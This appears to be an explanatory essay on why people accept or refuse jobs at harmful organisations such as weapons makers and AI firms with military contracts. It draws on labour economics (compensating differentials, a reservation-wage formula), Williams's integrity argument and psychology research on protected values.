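# Working for Harmful Organisations: Personal Limits, Pay and Justification

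## What it means to work for a harmful organisation

A harmful organisation is one whose products or conduct cause serious harm, in the judgement of its workers or of many outsiders. Tobacco companies and arms makers are the usual examples. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have studied why some people take jobs at such organisations while others refuse, how much pay affects that choice, and how those who accept justify themselves. Software engineers face this choice too, now that AI companies sell to armed forces.

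Anduril's *Machine Learning Research Engineer* (2026), an advertisement the American defence company posted in May, describes one such job. The engineer would shrink AI models to run on small devices in the field, and would prototype systems that plan missions, respond to voice commands and give military equipment more autonomy. The base salary is $220,000 to $292,000, plus shares. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the median software developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, so the bottom of Anduril's range is about 60 per cent higher. Because the job requires at least five years' experience in machine learning and the median covers developers of every kind, the gap doesn't measure what Anduril pays people to put up with military work.

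Suppose an engineer reads the advertisement, applies and accepts Anduril's offer. At least four explanations fit her decision, and in only one of them did the money get her past a personal limit (a point of harm, of closeness to harm or of pay at which she stops being willing to do a job).

### Four readings of an accepted job

In the story about price, she thinks the work does harm and would rather not do it, but the salary outweighs her reluctance. Some people describe themselves this way. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. One respondent wrote that applying to a certain company depended on "how much they are willing to buy my morals from me". Someone like this would turn down the same job if it paid too little.

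She may instead see no serious harm in the work. Of the 90 survey respondents who were in their final year or had recently graduated, 48 per cent had no concern about their labour serving military purposes. An engineer who shares their view has no reluctance for the pay to overcome. She compares Anduril's salary with others, as she would for any employer, so her acceptance doesn't show what she would do for money if she did object.

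Or she may think the job does good on balance. One student wrote, "It would be an honor to serve my country through my work," and might well accept a pay cut to do it. In another version of this reading, the organisation does harm but the worker's own presence does good. Philosophy Talk's *Harmful Jobs, Net Impact* gives the example of a law graduate with a job offer from the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose head is rolling back environmental rules. She thinks his agenda is harmful and wonders whether to join and soften it from inside.

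Finally, she may have no acceptable alternative. A respondent to the student survey would take "an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness. A reader asked the philosopher Gordon Marino (2010) whether it was moral to keep working for a cigarette company. Marino thought it was not, but he was unwilling to condemn someone who had no other decent job that would support a family. Choices made under that kind of pressure show very little about what a person would do for a comfortable salary. This reading also fits some jobs much better than others, since an engineer with five years of machine learning experience can probably find other work.

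The decision to work for a harmful organisation rarely shows by itself why someone made it. American and Canadian respondents applied to the largest technology companies at similar rates, 76 and 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the Canadians more often wrote of being desperate for any job, and the Americans more often wrote of pay and career. The groups are small, 29 and 61 people, and Abdalla and colleagues treat comparisons between them as exploratory. The students' priorities are just as hard to interpret. Of the six listed factors, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last, at 5.01. Students may have ranked ethics low because they would set aside their objections for enough money, or because they saw nothing wrong with any of these companies.

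Asking people for their reasons helps up to a point, but they may be rationalising, which means adopting a justification because it permits what they already want to do. In the student survey, many of the explanations came after respondents had been shown a conflict between their stated concerns and the companies they had applied to, which is when they most needed a good reason. A rationalisation can still be true. An engineer who tells herself that Anduril's software saves lives may be right, even if she believes it for the sake of the job. To identify her belief as a rationalisation, an interviewer would need to know whether she would hold it without a job offer, and a single interview cannot establish that.

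### Disagreeing about harm and disagreeing about what to do

Two of the readings depend on whether the organisation does harm at all, a factual dispute that is easy to confuse with a moral one. Two engineers might both hold that nobody should work for a company that does more harm than good. One accepts Anduril's offer because she believes its products protect allied countries, and the other declines because he believes they make war more likely. They share a moral principle but disagree about the facts. Another two engineers might agree that the products do harm, but one thinks it acceptable to take the job and give away half the salary, while the other thinks taking the job is wrong whatever happens to the money. Their disagreement is moral, so more facts about the weapons would not settle it.

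*Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, asks readers to work out which of four situations they are in. Its example is a person who plans to earn a high salary in a suspect industry and donate much of it. In the first situation, the industry turns out not to be harmful, so the job needs no excuse and the only question is whether a better one exists. In the second, the industry does harm, but the harm is of a permissible kind and smaller than the good that the donations do. In the third, the good is larger than the harm, but the job breaks a moral rule, such as the rule against harming innocent people, and the guide advises refusing it. In the fourth, the harm exceeds the good, and everyone agrees that one should not take the job.

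An observer who skips this step will mistake an engineer who sincerely believes in the product for someone with weak scruples. Researchers who study wages in immoral work need some way to decide which work counts as immoral. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, asked 45 students and then 303 people, broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland, to rate the same set of industries from very moral to very immoral. The two groups' ratings were closely correlated (0.91). The industries that the researchers had expected people to condemn included weapons manufacture and tobacco wholesaling. The ratings measure an industry's reputation in one country, not how much harm it does or what its own employees think of it. Schneider and colleagues also point out that a person in "immoral work" may personally do nothing harmful.

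Views also differ within a single profession. Among the final-year students and recent graduates, 58 per cent of the men were unconcerned about military use of their labour, against 30 per cent of everyone else. Respondents also underestimated their peers' concern, guessing that only 17 per cent of their field were concerned or strongly concerned, when 30 per cent of respondents were. So a claim that someone works for a harmful organisation is incomplete unless it specifies who considers the organisation harmful.

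### Three kinds of limit

People who do admit a harm can stop at different places. Some set a limit on the harm that the organisation does. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, asked how they felt about colleagues taking on three kinds of military work. For lethal autonomous weapons, 58 per cent were strongly opposed; for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, 20 per cent; for military logistics, 6 per cent. The customer is the state's security apparatus in each case, and opinion shifts with what the product does. (Opposing someone else's work is not quite the same as having a limit of one's own.)

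Companies also differ in which military uses of their work they will accept. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports interviews with AI firms about working with the US Department of Defense. Most interviewees placed ethical use on a spectrum from commercial applications to lethal ones. Several start-ups would not supply technology for killing, even under human control. The majority would accept a contract that could have lethal results, and no interviewee called the ethics of military use an absolute deal breaker.

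A limit on closeness restricts how near a worker's own job can be to the harm. One student wrote that they would still apply to a company that provides cloud services to the military, but that this would weigh on whether they accepted an offer. Another "would feel differently" about companies that directly developed arms. 80,000 Hours tells readers to judge the particular job rather than the industry, noting that American finance employs about six million people, from compliance staff to traders. Philosophy Now's *Moral Decision Making for a Job Search* distinguishes a job that is wrong in itself from wrong acts within an ordinary job. For example, a lawyer who deliberately writes obscure licence agreements does wrong, but being a lawyer doesn't require it.

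Closeness matters morally because of complicity, which is responsibility for taking part in, or contributing to, a wrong that someone else mainly commits. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, define it as a secondary contribution that helps, or could help, to cause the wrong. People who plan and commit a wrong together are more than complicit, because each is a principal and bears full responsibility. Someone who only pardons the wrong afterwards is not complicit, because they contributed nothing to it. The causal part of this definition is disputed, and Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, bases liability on one person having authorised another to act. Both accounts require a wrong to be complicit in, so the engineers' argument about what the weapons are for still matters.

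A person may also have a limit on pay. Economists call the lowest pay at which she will accept a given job her reservation wage. If the engineer accepts Anduril's offer of $220,000, this shows only that her reservation wage for that job is $220,000 or less. It might be $219,000 or $120,000. To measure her reluctance, we would subtract her reservation wage for a job with the same hours, tasks and prospects at a company she has no objection to from her reservation wage at Anduril. If the two are equal, she had no reluctance. If no salary would have persuaded her, her reluctance cannot be measured this way, and her limit is one of harm or closeness.

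Two different concerns may lie behind any of these limits. An outcome motive is concern about how much harm happens, while a participation motive is concern about taking part in it oneself. The two usually favour the same choice, but they can favour different ones when the work is replaceable, meaning that someone else would do it if this person refused. Schneider and colleagues built a laboratory job market with replaceable work at the University of Zurich. Participants could earn money by passing on a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association, and a computer filled any vacancy they left. One participant understood that refusing would not change the final donations but still asked to withdraw, giving up substantial earnings. An aversion to taking part can explain that decision, but concern about the size of the donations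 cannot.

### Joining, staying and leaving

The discussion so far has been about whether to accept a job offer, but many people face the question only after years in a post. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in 2023. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she thought of it as a dream company and first worked on software to route electricity more efficiently through power grids. She started to question her role as she learned about Project Nimbus, a Google contract that supplies AI tools to Israel's military. In April 2026 Google announced a contract with the Pentagon for classified military AI. Liguori stopped work the next day, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October.

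She never faced the choice in Anduril's advertisement. Her situation changed partly because her employer's conduct changed and partly because she learned more about it. Either can lead a worker to a limit she did not foresee when she joined. Her stated reasons involve both motives. She told Biddle that she could not bear to stay with an employer that would be helping to kill, and wrote to colleagues that she no longer believed the technology would be good for society overall.

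An employee who resigns also loses more than a candidate who turns down an offer. She gives up a salary she lives on, her colleagues, and sometimes shares that she would receive only by staying, while the candidate gives up a salary she has never had. So a person can stay at a company she would now refuse to join without being inconsistent or having lowered her standards.

Some people stay in order to object. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes fighting the Pentagon deal from the inside, including making his case to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, over lunch. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he spent months urging stronger restrictions and resigned after Google signed. Around 600 employees had reportedly opposed the agreement. Staying at Google during those months was part of his opposition, but an outsider who knew only that he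 worked there could have taken it for consent.

### The rival views

One view, which goes back at least to Adam Smith, is that people are reluctant to do disreputable work but will do it for enough pay. Others hold that a person of integrity, who acts in keeping with the commitments that make her who she is, should refuse certain work at any salary. Some think that whether a job is acceptable depends on the worker's degree of complicity, and so largely on what she contributes and how directly. Defenders of taking the job say that it can be harmless or even useful because someone else would have done the work and might have done more harm, as a writer for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2013) argued about corporate lawyers. Still others doubt that people's stated limits guide their choices at all, and think people adjust them to fit the work they already do.

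## The view that enough pay overcomes reluctance

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that employers have to pay extra for disgrace, just as they do for dirt or danger. In *Inequalities Arising from the Nature of the Employments Themselves*, a part of *The Wealth of Nations*, he said that pay varies first with how agreeable the work is, which includes its honour as well as its ease and cleanliness. Honourable professions could pay less because respect was part of the reward, while "disgrace has the contrary effect." Butchers, whose trade he called brutal and odious, earned more than most common tradesmen, and the public executioner earned the most for the amount of work he did.

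Smith's fullest example was stage performers. Opera singers and dancers had rare talents, but people looked down on anyone who performed for a living, so their pay had to compensate them for the discredit as well as reward the talent. Many others had the same talents but disdained to use them this way. Smith predicted that if public opinion changed, more people would apply and competition would lower the pay. The performers' work harmed nobody, and the extra pay made up for other people's disapproval. An engineer may instead be reluctant because she herself believes that her work will hurt people, so Smith's argument extends to her only if pay can outweigh that kind of reluctance too.

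### From disgrace to a price

Economists call the extra pay that makes up for an unattractive feature of a job a compensating wage differential. Williams (2015), in *Equalizing wage differentials*, sets out a simple version of the idea by the economist Sherwin Rosen. Two jobs are alike except that one exposes workers to polluted air. The extra money that would make the dirty job as good as the clean one differs from worker to worker. A worker takes the dirty job if it pays more than her figure on top of the clean wage, and turns it down if it pays less. In Rosen's view, a worker sells her labour and also buys the features of her job, so someone in a pleasant job pays for it by earning less.

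If the unattractive feature is harm to strangers instead of dirty air, a personal limit becomes a price, the smallest amount of extra pay for which a person will do the work. People make similar trades with other things they care about deeply. Chang (2001) points out in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends* that most people would refuse a lump sum to be exposed to known carcinogens, yet many accept higher wages for jobs that expose them. Many also leave close friends behind for better-paid work far away. A worker is entitled to risk her own health in a way that she isn't entitled to risk a stranger's life. That difference matters to whether she should take the job, but the price view is about whether she will take it.

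The view is compatible with strong scruples. Someone who would need an extra $200,000 a year to work for a harmful organisation has a price, but few employers would pay it, so her refusals fit the view as well as another person's acceptance does. A single decision can almost never refute the view, because a defender can always say that the offer was too low. Its testable claims are about how choices change when pay or the job changes, and about wages and hiring across a labour market.

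### A rule for accepting a job

Schneider and colleagues state the view as a formula. A worker accepts a job if:

wage − effort cost − (aversion × perceived immorality) ≥ value of the best alternative

The effort cost covers anything unpleasant about the job that has nothing to do with morality. Perceived immorality is zero for a job that involves no wrongdoing and rises as the job seems more immoral. Aversion is how much a particular worker minds doing work that seems immoral. The best alternative may be another job or no job.

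Aversion can represent worry about what others will think, which was Smith's subject, or what economists call impure altruism, which here means discomfort at one's own part in something bad. Either way, it is a participation motive, because the formula does not include the total amount of harm in the world.

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla each have an alternative worth $100,000 a year. A weapons company offers all three the same job, with no effort cost and a perceived immorality of 1. Their aversions are $10,000, $40,000 and $200,000. Each person's reservation wage is then $100,000 plus their aversion.

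| Worker | Aversion | Reservation wage | At $120,000 | At $150,000 | At $300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | $10,000 | $110,000 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Ben | $40,000 | $140,000 | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| Carla | $200,000 | $300,000 | refuses | refuses | accepts |

Carla would refuse $299,000 but accept $300,000, because at $300,000 she is exactly as well off as she would be with her alternative, and the formula counts a tie as acceptance. Someone who had seen her turn down only ordinary salaries might think no money could persuade her.

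### Why accepting does not reveal the limit

Ben turns down $120,000 because he subtracts $40,000 for his aversion, which makes the job worth $80,000 to him, and his alternative is worth $100,000. Suppose he then reads more about the company's products and decides that the work is only a quarter as bad as he thought. (Schneider and colleagues give each job one level of perceived immorality, but the level can also differ between workers.) His aversion is still $40,000, but he multiplies it by 0.25, so he subtracts only $10,000. The job is now worth $110,000 to him, and he accepts.

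Or suppose Ben still thinks the work is just as bad, but his employer lays him off and his next best option is worth only $70,000. The weapons job is still worth $80,000 to him, so he accepts the $120,000 salary he refused before. Anna also accepts it. An observer would see the same choice in all three cases, but Anna accepts because she never minded the work much, while Ben accepts in one case because he has changed his mind about the harm and in the other because he has lost a good alternative.

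Even an exact reservation wage would not reveal how much someone minds doing harm. Once Ben has changed his mind about the products, he will take the job for $110,000, just like Anna, and the two would respond identically to every salary the company could offer. His choices about this job depend on his aversion to doing harm multiplied by how immoral he thinks the job is, so nobody could infer his aversion from them without also finding out what he believes the job does.

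Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, makes the same point about choice in general: "With different beliefs, the same preferences lead to different choices." He adds that a person may choose the worse of two options because she wrongly believes the better one is unavailable. For example, an engineer might accept a weapons job that she would have refused if she had known a medical software company would hire her.

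The value of the alternative matters most for people with few options. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill objected that Smith had the facts backwards. He wrote that the most repulsive work was "almost invariably paid the worst of all", because the people who did it had no choice. Only workers whom every employer wanted could be selective. Mill thought disagreeable work would earn extra pay if labour were scarce.

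His objection fits the formula, even though he was writing about exhausting and revolting work rather than immoral work. If Ben's best alternative were worth $20,000, he would take the weapons job for $60,000 without minding it any less. A low wage for bad work may therefore show how poor the workers' alternatives are but reveal little about their scruples.

The formula handles extreme need less well. Even if Carla's alternative were worth nothing, she would still refuse $120,000, because the formula treats a dollar as worth the same to a destitute person as to a rich one. Rosen's version is more flexible because the compensation a worker requires can depend on how much she already has to live on, so someone who badly needs money may ask for less.

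### Higher wages and the people who take them

Schneider and colleagues derive two predictions about labour markets from this formula. One is that immoral work pays a premium. Suppose employers need two of the three workers, whose circumstances are again as in the table. They can pay $100,000 for a job nobody objects to, but they must pay $140,000 for the weapons job because Ben will not take it for less. If the job had a perceived immorality of 2, the reservation wages would be $120,000, $180,000 and $500,000, and employers would have to pay $180,000.

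The general proof works the same way. When a job seems more immoral, fewer people will do it at any given wage, so the wage has to rise until employers can fill their vacancies. The proof holds only on the assumption that employers don't want fewer workers for the more immoral job. Schneider and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that firms would have no reason to operate in immoral industries if doing so were less profitable.

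The size of the premium depends on the last worker employers need to hire. If they needed only Anna, it would be $10,000, and if they needed all three, it would be $200,000. Williams makes this point about compensating differentials in general, saying that the gap in pay reflects the preferences of the marginal worker, the one who is just willing to take the job. A weapons factory in a town with plenty of people like Anna could pay almost nothing extra, however strongly people like Carla felt. A small premium is therefore poor evidence that most people have weak scruples, and a large one doesn't show that everyone in the industry had to overcome strong ones.

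The other prediction is sorting, in which the people who mind least end up in the immoral jobs. At a wage of $140,000, only people with an aversion of $40,000 or less accept. This cutoff is exact only because the workers are otherwise alike. A fourth worker, David, has an aversion of $30,000 but an alternative worth $130,000, so he would need $160,000. He turns the job down, while Ben, who minds it more, takes it. Workers in real labour markets differ in their alternatives, their skills and how hard they find the work, so sorting there should be partial. Schneider and colleagues found both a premium and sorting in their laboratory markets, where they could hold most such differences fixed.

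Together, the predictions imply that the people most willing to do harm profit from the scruples of others. Anna would have worked for $110,000 but earns $140,000, because Carla refuses and employers have to attract Ben. Schneider and colleagues call this "perverse" and contrast it with the economist Gregory Mankiw's theory of just deserts, which holds that people should receive what they contribute to society. However, employers with bad reputations have to pay more for labour, and so bear part of the cost of the harm they do. Smith made a similar observation about performers, writing that they were paid lavishly partly because people despised them, though it seemed absurd to do both.

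### Does a price misdescribe a value?

Some philosophers think that anyone who puts a price on a moral commitment misunderstands what a commitment is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone offers a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to measure companionship in money is part of what makes someone capable of it, so a person who sincerely named a figure would not have that kind of relationship. Applied to work, his argument implies that an engineer who names her fee for building weapons lacks a commitment against building them.

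Raz claims that neither companionship nor money is better than the other, and that they are not equally good either. If companionship were worth more than money, Chang explains, people should be as eager to buy friends as they are unwilling to sell them.

Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. She imagines someone who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson argues that this person would think about what she owes her mother and her friend, and has no reason to rank the two on one scale. An engineer might likewise ask what she owes the people a weapon could kill, and her salary would be irrelevant to that question.

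Chang rejects both arguments. If someone judges that a friendship is worth more than a dollar, she has compared the two, and it would be odd to conclude that she is no longer a friend. Being willing to compare things is different from being willing to sell them. Chang also argues that things can be comparable without having some single value in common.

Raz treats jobs differently from cash offers. He thinks people can give up companionship for a job, though not for "naked money", because work and companionship are both parts of a life and each person may decide how to balance them. His objection therefore applies less strongly to an ordinary salary, which comes with work that may be worth doing for other reasons, than to a bonus that a company offers an engineer specifically to drop her objections.

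An economist can also reply that the formula describes behaviour without justifying it. Ben's $40,000 is the difference in pay at which his decision changes. It doesn't follow that the money makes the work right, or that he values his conscience at $40,000. As Hausman notes, economists' axioms of rational choice don't specify what sorts of things people prefer, and a person's preferences can include moral commitments.

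That reply answers the charge that economists endorse the sale of scruples, but it defends the description less well. Hausman argues that preferences are a person's overall evaluations of her options. Defining them as patterns of choice makes explanations trivial, he argues, because we would be saying that someone chose a job because she preferred it, and preferred it because she chose it. So Ben's aversion can explain his decision only if it corresponds to something in how he evaluates the job. Suppose he never weighed the harm against the salary and asked only what he owed to other people. The formula might still predict his choice correctly, which would be enough to forecast wages, but we could not judge his character from it.

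The formula also assumes that every worker's aversion is a finite number, so anyone would take the job for a high enough wage. Schneider and colleagues build this into their model without testing it, and no experiment with a limited budget could establish it. Rationality doesn't require it either, since a worker who ranks her alternative above the weapons job at every possible salary can satisfy all five axioms Hausman lists. The philosopher James Griffin calls this kind of ranking "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another.

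## The view that some work should be refused at any pay

Economists can describe a worker who would refuse a job at any salary, but that description does not give her a reason to refuse. Many philosophers look for such a reason in the work of Bernard Williams. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), J. J. C. Smart defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever has the best consequences for everyone's welfare, and Williams attacks it, partly with a story about a job offer.

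### George the chemist

George has just taken his doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His poor health rules out some kinds of work. His wife works to support the family, and their small children are suffering because the couple struggle to look after them. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons.

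The older man is not very keen on them himself. But the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins it, and he knows the job would otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably push the research forward faster. He is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

Almost everything in the story favours accepting the job. The family needs the salary, and George would slow down work that he wants nobody to do. A utilitarian would think it obvious that he should accept, but Williams says many people would wonder whether that could be the right answer.

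Williams pairs George with Jim, a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one. The utilitarian answer is also that Jim should obviously do it. Williams thinks this answer may be correct, but he doesn't think it is obvious.

### The integrity argument

Williams starts from what he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, George is responsible for whatever he knowingly fails to prevent, including what his rival does in the laboratory. His duty then depends on what other people want. On this view, he ought to take the job because his rival is keen to do the work. If the rival were lazy or had chosen another career, George might have to refuse it.

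People usually find happiness by caring about other things rather than by pursuing it directly. Williams calls the deepest of these attachments commitments. A person can be committed to a friend, a career or a cause, and Williams's examples of causes include the abolition of chemical and biological warfare. Utilitarians should want people to have commitments, since people who have them may well be happier.

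When George makes his decision, however, a utilitarian has to treat his commitment as one source of satisfaction among many. The children's welfare and the speed of the weapons research also count, and together they outweigh it. Williams thinks it absurd to expect George to see his commitment this way. If he has built his life around opposing these weapons, he cannot set that aside because a more enthusiastic man would otherwise take the job. Demanding that he do so would cut his actions off from his convictions, and Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

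A utilitarian could answer that George will feel dreadful in the laboratory and that the calculation already includes his distress. The economists' formula for accepting a job also subtracts a worker's aversion from the wage. Williams replies that George's bad feelings express his belief that the work is wrong. They are not a separate drawback, like a long commute, for which an employer could compensate him. If George came to believe that taking the job was right, he would no longer have a reason for the distress, and a consistent utilitarian would give it little weight or none.

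Williams's argument does not establish a rule that George must refuse. Williams writes that his points do not solve such dilemmas by themselves, though he adds that in George's case the utilitarian solution "would be wrong". He supposes that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, so integrity can be outweighed when nineteen lives are at stake. On the similarly moderate reading in *The Meaning of Integrity*, a master's thesis on the argument, George may have impartial reasons to accept, but they cannot require him to ignore the reasons that come from his commitment. Williams does not discuss whether higher pay would change what George should do.

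### Other grounds for refusing

George still has a decision to make, whereas Harry Frankfurt was interested in people who find that they cannot do what they have decided on. In *On the Necessity of Ideals* (1993), he describes a mother who concludes, after careful thought, that she should give up her child for adoption, but cannot go through with it when the moment comes. She cares about the child in a way that leaves her unable to will the act, even though nobody is stopping her and she has not thought of a new argument. Frankfurt calls this condition volitional necessity.

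A worker who refuses in this way would not change her mind for a higher offer, because she isn't comparing offers. She might not know her limit in advance. The mother discovers hers only when she tries to act, and it conflicts with her own judgement about what is best. Frankfurt's idea explains how a limit can be so firm, but it doesn't show that the limit is a good one, since a bigot may find it unthinkable to share a table with people he despises.

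Cheshire Calhoun argues in *Standing for Something* (1995) that integrity is a social virtue, not a private matter between a person and her commitments. A person with integrity stands by her best judgement in front of others who are also trying to work out what is worth doing. Giving up that judgement for a reward is a failure because it treats the judgement as if it should not matter to anyone else. On Calhoun's account, if George declined the post and used the commute as an excuse, he would avoid weapons research without standing for anything.

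Avishai Margalit comes closest to an absolute prohibition. In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), a book about politics, he favours most compromises but says people must never agree to establish or maintain a regime of cruelty and humiliation, whatever they would gain. Someone who extended this rule from treaties to employment contracts could say that nobody should run a slave-labour camp at any salary. The rule would not cover most jobs in tobacco or weapons.

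Margalit's limit would apply to everyone, while the limit Williams describes applies only to people with a commitment against the work. A chemist who had never cared about biological weapons could not refuse the post on grounds of integrity, though he might have other grounds. Williams's argument therefore supports the claim that some people should refuse certain work, but showing that everyone should refuse it requires an argument about the work itself.

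### Self-indulgence, clean hands and bad commitments

The most personal objection to George is that he is protecting his own comfort while his children go without. Williams admits that this charge of "self-indulgent squeamishness" is powerful, and thinks it can prompt someone to check how seriously he believes an act is wrong. But it cannot show that he is mistaken, because it assumes that his objection is only an unpleasant feeling, which is the point in dispute. This answer works best against utilitarian critics. George's wife could accept that his belief is sincere and still think his duty to the family outweighs his opposition to a laboratory that will carry on without him.

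In his half of the book, Smart makes a related criticism of people who follow moral rules regardless of the results. He says they are open to a charge of heartlessness, because they seem to prefer "abstract conformity to a rule" to preventing avoidable misery. Applied to George, the criticism is that he would avoid working on the weapons at the expense of the people they would reach sooner.

Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, defends such rules against the charge that they show excessive concern with one's own purity. He argues that the harm is equally bad whoever causes it, but that George is accountable for his own actions and not for his rival's. This makes George's refusal look less vain, but it does not help the victims. How much they would lose by his refusal depends on how zealous the rival is, and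 George has only the older chemist's word for that.

A person can also show integrity by keeping a terrible commitment. *The basic moralist response to Williams' integrity objection*, a short web essay, gives an example that it attributes to Williams. A Nazi officer is about to order the execution of a Jewish prisoner, and someone offers him a bribe to call it off. He shows integrity by refusing the money, but the prisoner would have been better off with a corrupt officer. Whether a person deserves credit for refusing any sum therefore depends on what he is refusing to do. Anyone who defends absolute limits has to say which commitments deserve respect, and cannot rely only on how deeply they are held.

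Ashford (2000), in *Utilitarianism, Integrity, and Partiality*, argues against those who appeal to integrity to keep morality's demands modest. In her view, what makes integrity valuable commits us to extremely demanding obligations in the world as it is, on any plausible account of morality, including Williams's own. If George thinks of himself as a man who opposes mass killing, for instance, it is hard to see how he could live up to that by turning down one job and doing nothing else. Ashford's argument implies that an appeal to integrity won't free him from costly duties to strangers, though it doesn't imply that he should take the post.

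### What people say they would never trade

Psychologists call a value protected if a person says it should not be traded for money or other goods, no matter how much is offered. Some of their research bears on Joseph Raz's claim that anyone who would put a price on companionship is not capable of it. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) tested whether observers condemn people for weighing such values against money.

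In their first experiment, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from Marxists to libertarians. The students judged routine purchases, such as food or a lawyer's services, and what the researchers called taboo trade-offs, such as buying votes, human organs or a substitute to serve one's prison sentence. On a seven-point scale, moral outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo trades and 2.68 for the routine ones. The libertarians were barely annoyed by either, so which trades people find unthinkable depends partly on the political group they belong to.

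The second experiment asked 228 people about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or on things like equipment and salaries. Observers were most outraged when he thought for a long time and chose not to pay for the transplant (an average of 5.71). Even when he saved the boy, they were more outraged if he had thought for a long time (3.43) than if he had decided quickly (1.51). In another version, Robert had one liver and two dying boys, and observers were less outraged if he thought for a long time (3.18) than if he decided quickly (4.37).

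An engineer who asks for a week to consider a weapons company's offer may therefore lose her friends' respect even if she declines. Tetlock and colleagues measured reactions to a character in a story, so they did not show that anyone's own limits are absolute. Their results do suggest that people have a reason to call their limits absolute whether or not they are, since those who admit to weighing the money look worse.

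Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that protected values come from rules about action and so reflect a participation motive. They asked people about buying the last share on special offer in an objectionable company, when somebody else would buy it otherwise and the share price would stay the same either way. People with protected values tended to say that buying it would still be wrong. The buyer is in much the same position as George, except that George's rival would do more harm than he would.

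Lim and Baron found the same pattern when they surveyed 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States about twenty actions, including exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. In 54.5 per cent of answers, students said the action should never be allowed, and in another 28.8 per cent they opposed it unless the benefits were great enough. Of those who objected absolutely, 84 per cent thought it wrong to own any investment in a company or government that did it, compared with 51 per cent of those who objected conditionally.

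The students with absolute objections also paid less attention to quantity. Only 36 per cent of them said the action would be worse if twice as many people did it, compared with 50 per cent of the conditional objectors. They were also more likely to think that people who defended the action were really looking out for themselves (85 per cent, compared with 60 per cent). This is a reason to be cautious when someone with a firm limit explains why other people took the job.

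### Whether these values survive questioning

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, suspected that many people call a value absolute because they haven't tried to think of exceptions. In the first of seven experiments, they interviewed 50 students about thirteen situations. One was exposing steelworkers to hazardous chemicals, which 80 per cent said no benefit could justify. Across all the situations, 57 per cent of answers were absolute. When the interviewer asked for a benefit that might make the action acceptable, students could think of one for about half of those answers, but changed only about a tenth of them.

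A later experiment with 63 participants made a better comparison by having some of them look for exceptions to only half of the items. Absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and barely changed on the rest (46 to 47 per cent). Participants looked for exceptions to 51 answers that they had first given as absolute. They gave up 17 of these, kept 16 despite having just written down an exception, and could not think of an exception to the other 18.

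People also relaxed their limits when the harm became unlikely. In another experiment, 49 participants acted as an official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, which might, for example, halve child malnutrition in the poorest countries but drive a wild plant to extinction. Baron and Leshner counted participants as having a protected value if, for instance, they said the wheat was acceptable only if it caused no harm. The table shows how often people approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

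| Chance of harm | Approval without a protected value | Approval with a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

Someone who literally accepts no harm should never approve the wheat, but these participants approved it in 43 per cent of cases when the risk was tiny. They may have treated one in ten million as zero. Baron and Leshner tested this possibility in a further experiment that varied both the amount and the probability of harm, and people with protected values responded to both.

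Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". Their results support a milder claim, since participants in the 63-person experiment kept two-thirds of their absolute answers when asked directly for exceptions. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, also found some stability. People with few protected values changed their choices when the same environmental outcomes were described as gains or as losses, while people with strong ones did not. Nobody in Baron and Leshner's experiments had a job or a salary at stake, and they say that their results do not show how people behave.

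### A very high price or a different kind of reason

If George accepted the job once the older chemist doubled the salary, he would have had a price all along. If he refused every offer, an economist could still say that his price was infinite. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that people with protected values seem to act as if those values had infinite utility, and they question whether the idea is coherent. If avoiding weapons work had infinite utility for George, he would have to turn down a job at a paint company with even a one-in-a-million chance of taking on such work, because a tiny chance of an infinite loss is still an infinite expected loss. The participants who approved the wheat did not reason this way, and few people could.

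Alternatively, George's commitment may determine what counts as a reason. On this reading, he thinks a salary of any size is the wrong sort of thing to justify helping to make these weapons. Other considerations might still justify it, such as a chance to sabotage the programme or to develop an antidote. A limit of this kind can rule out doing the work for any amount of money without ruling it out for every other reason, which would explain how someone could agree with Williams about both George and Jim.

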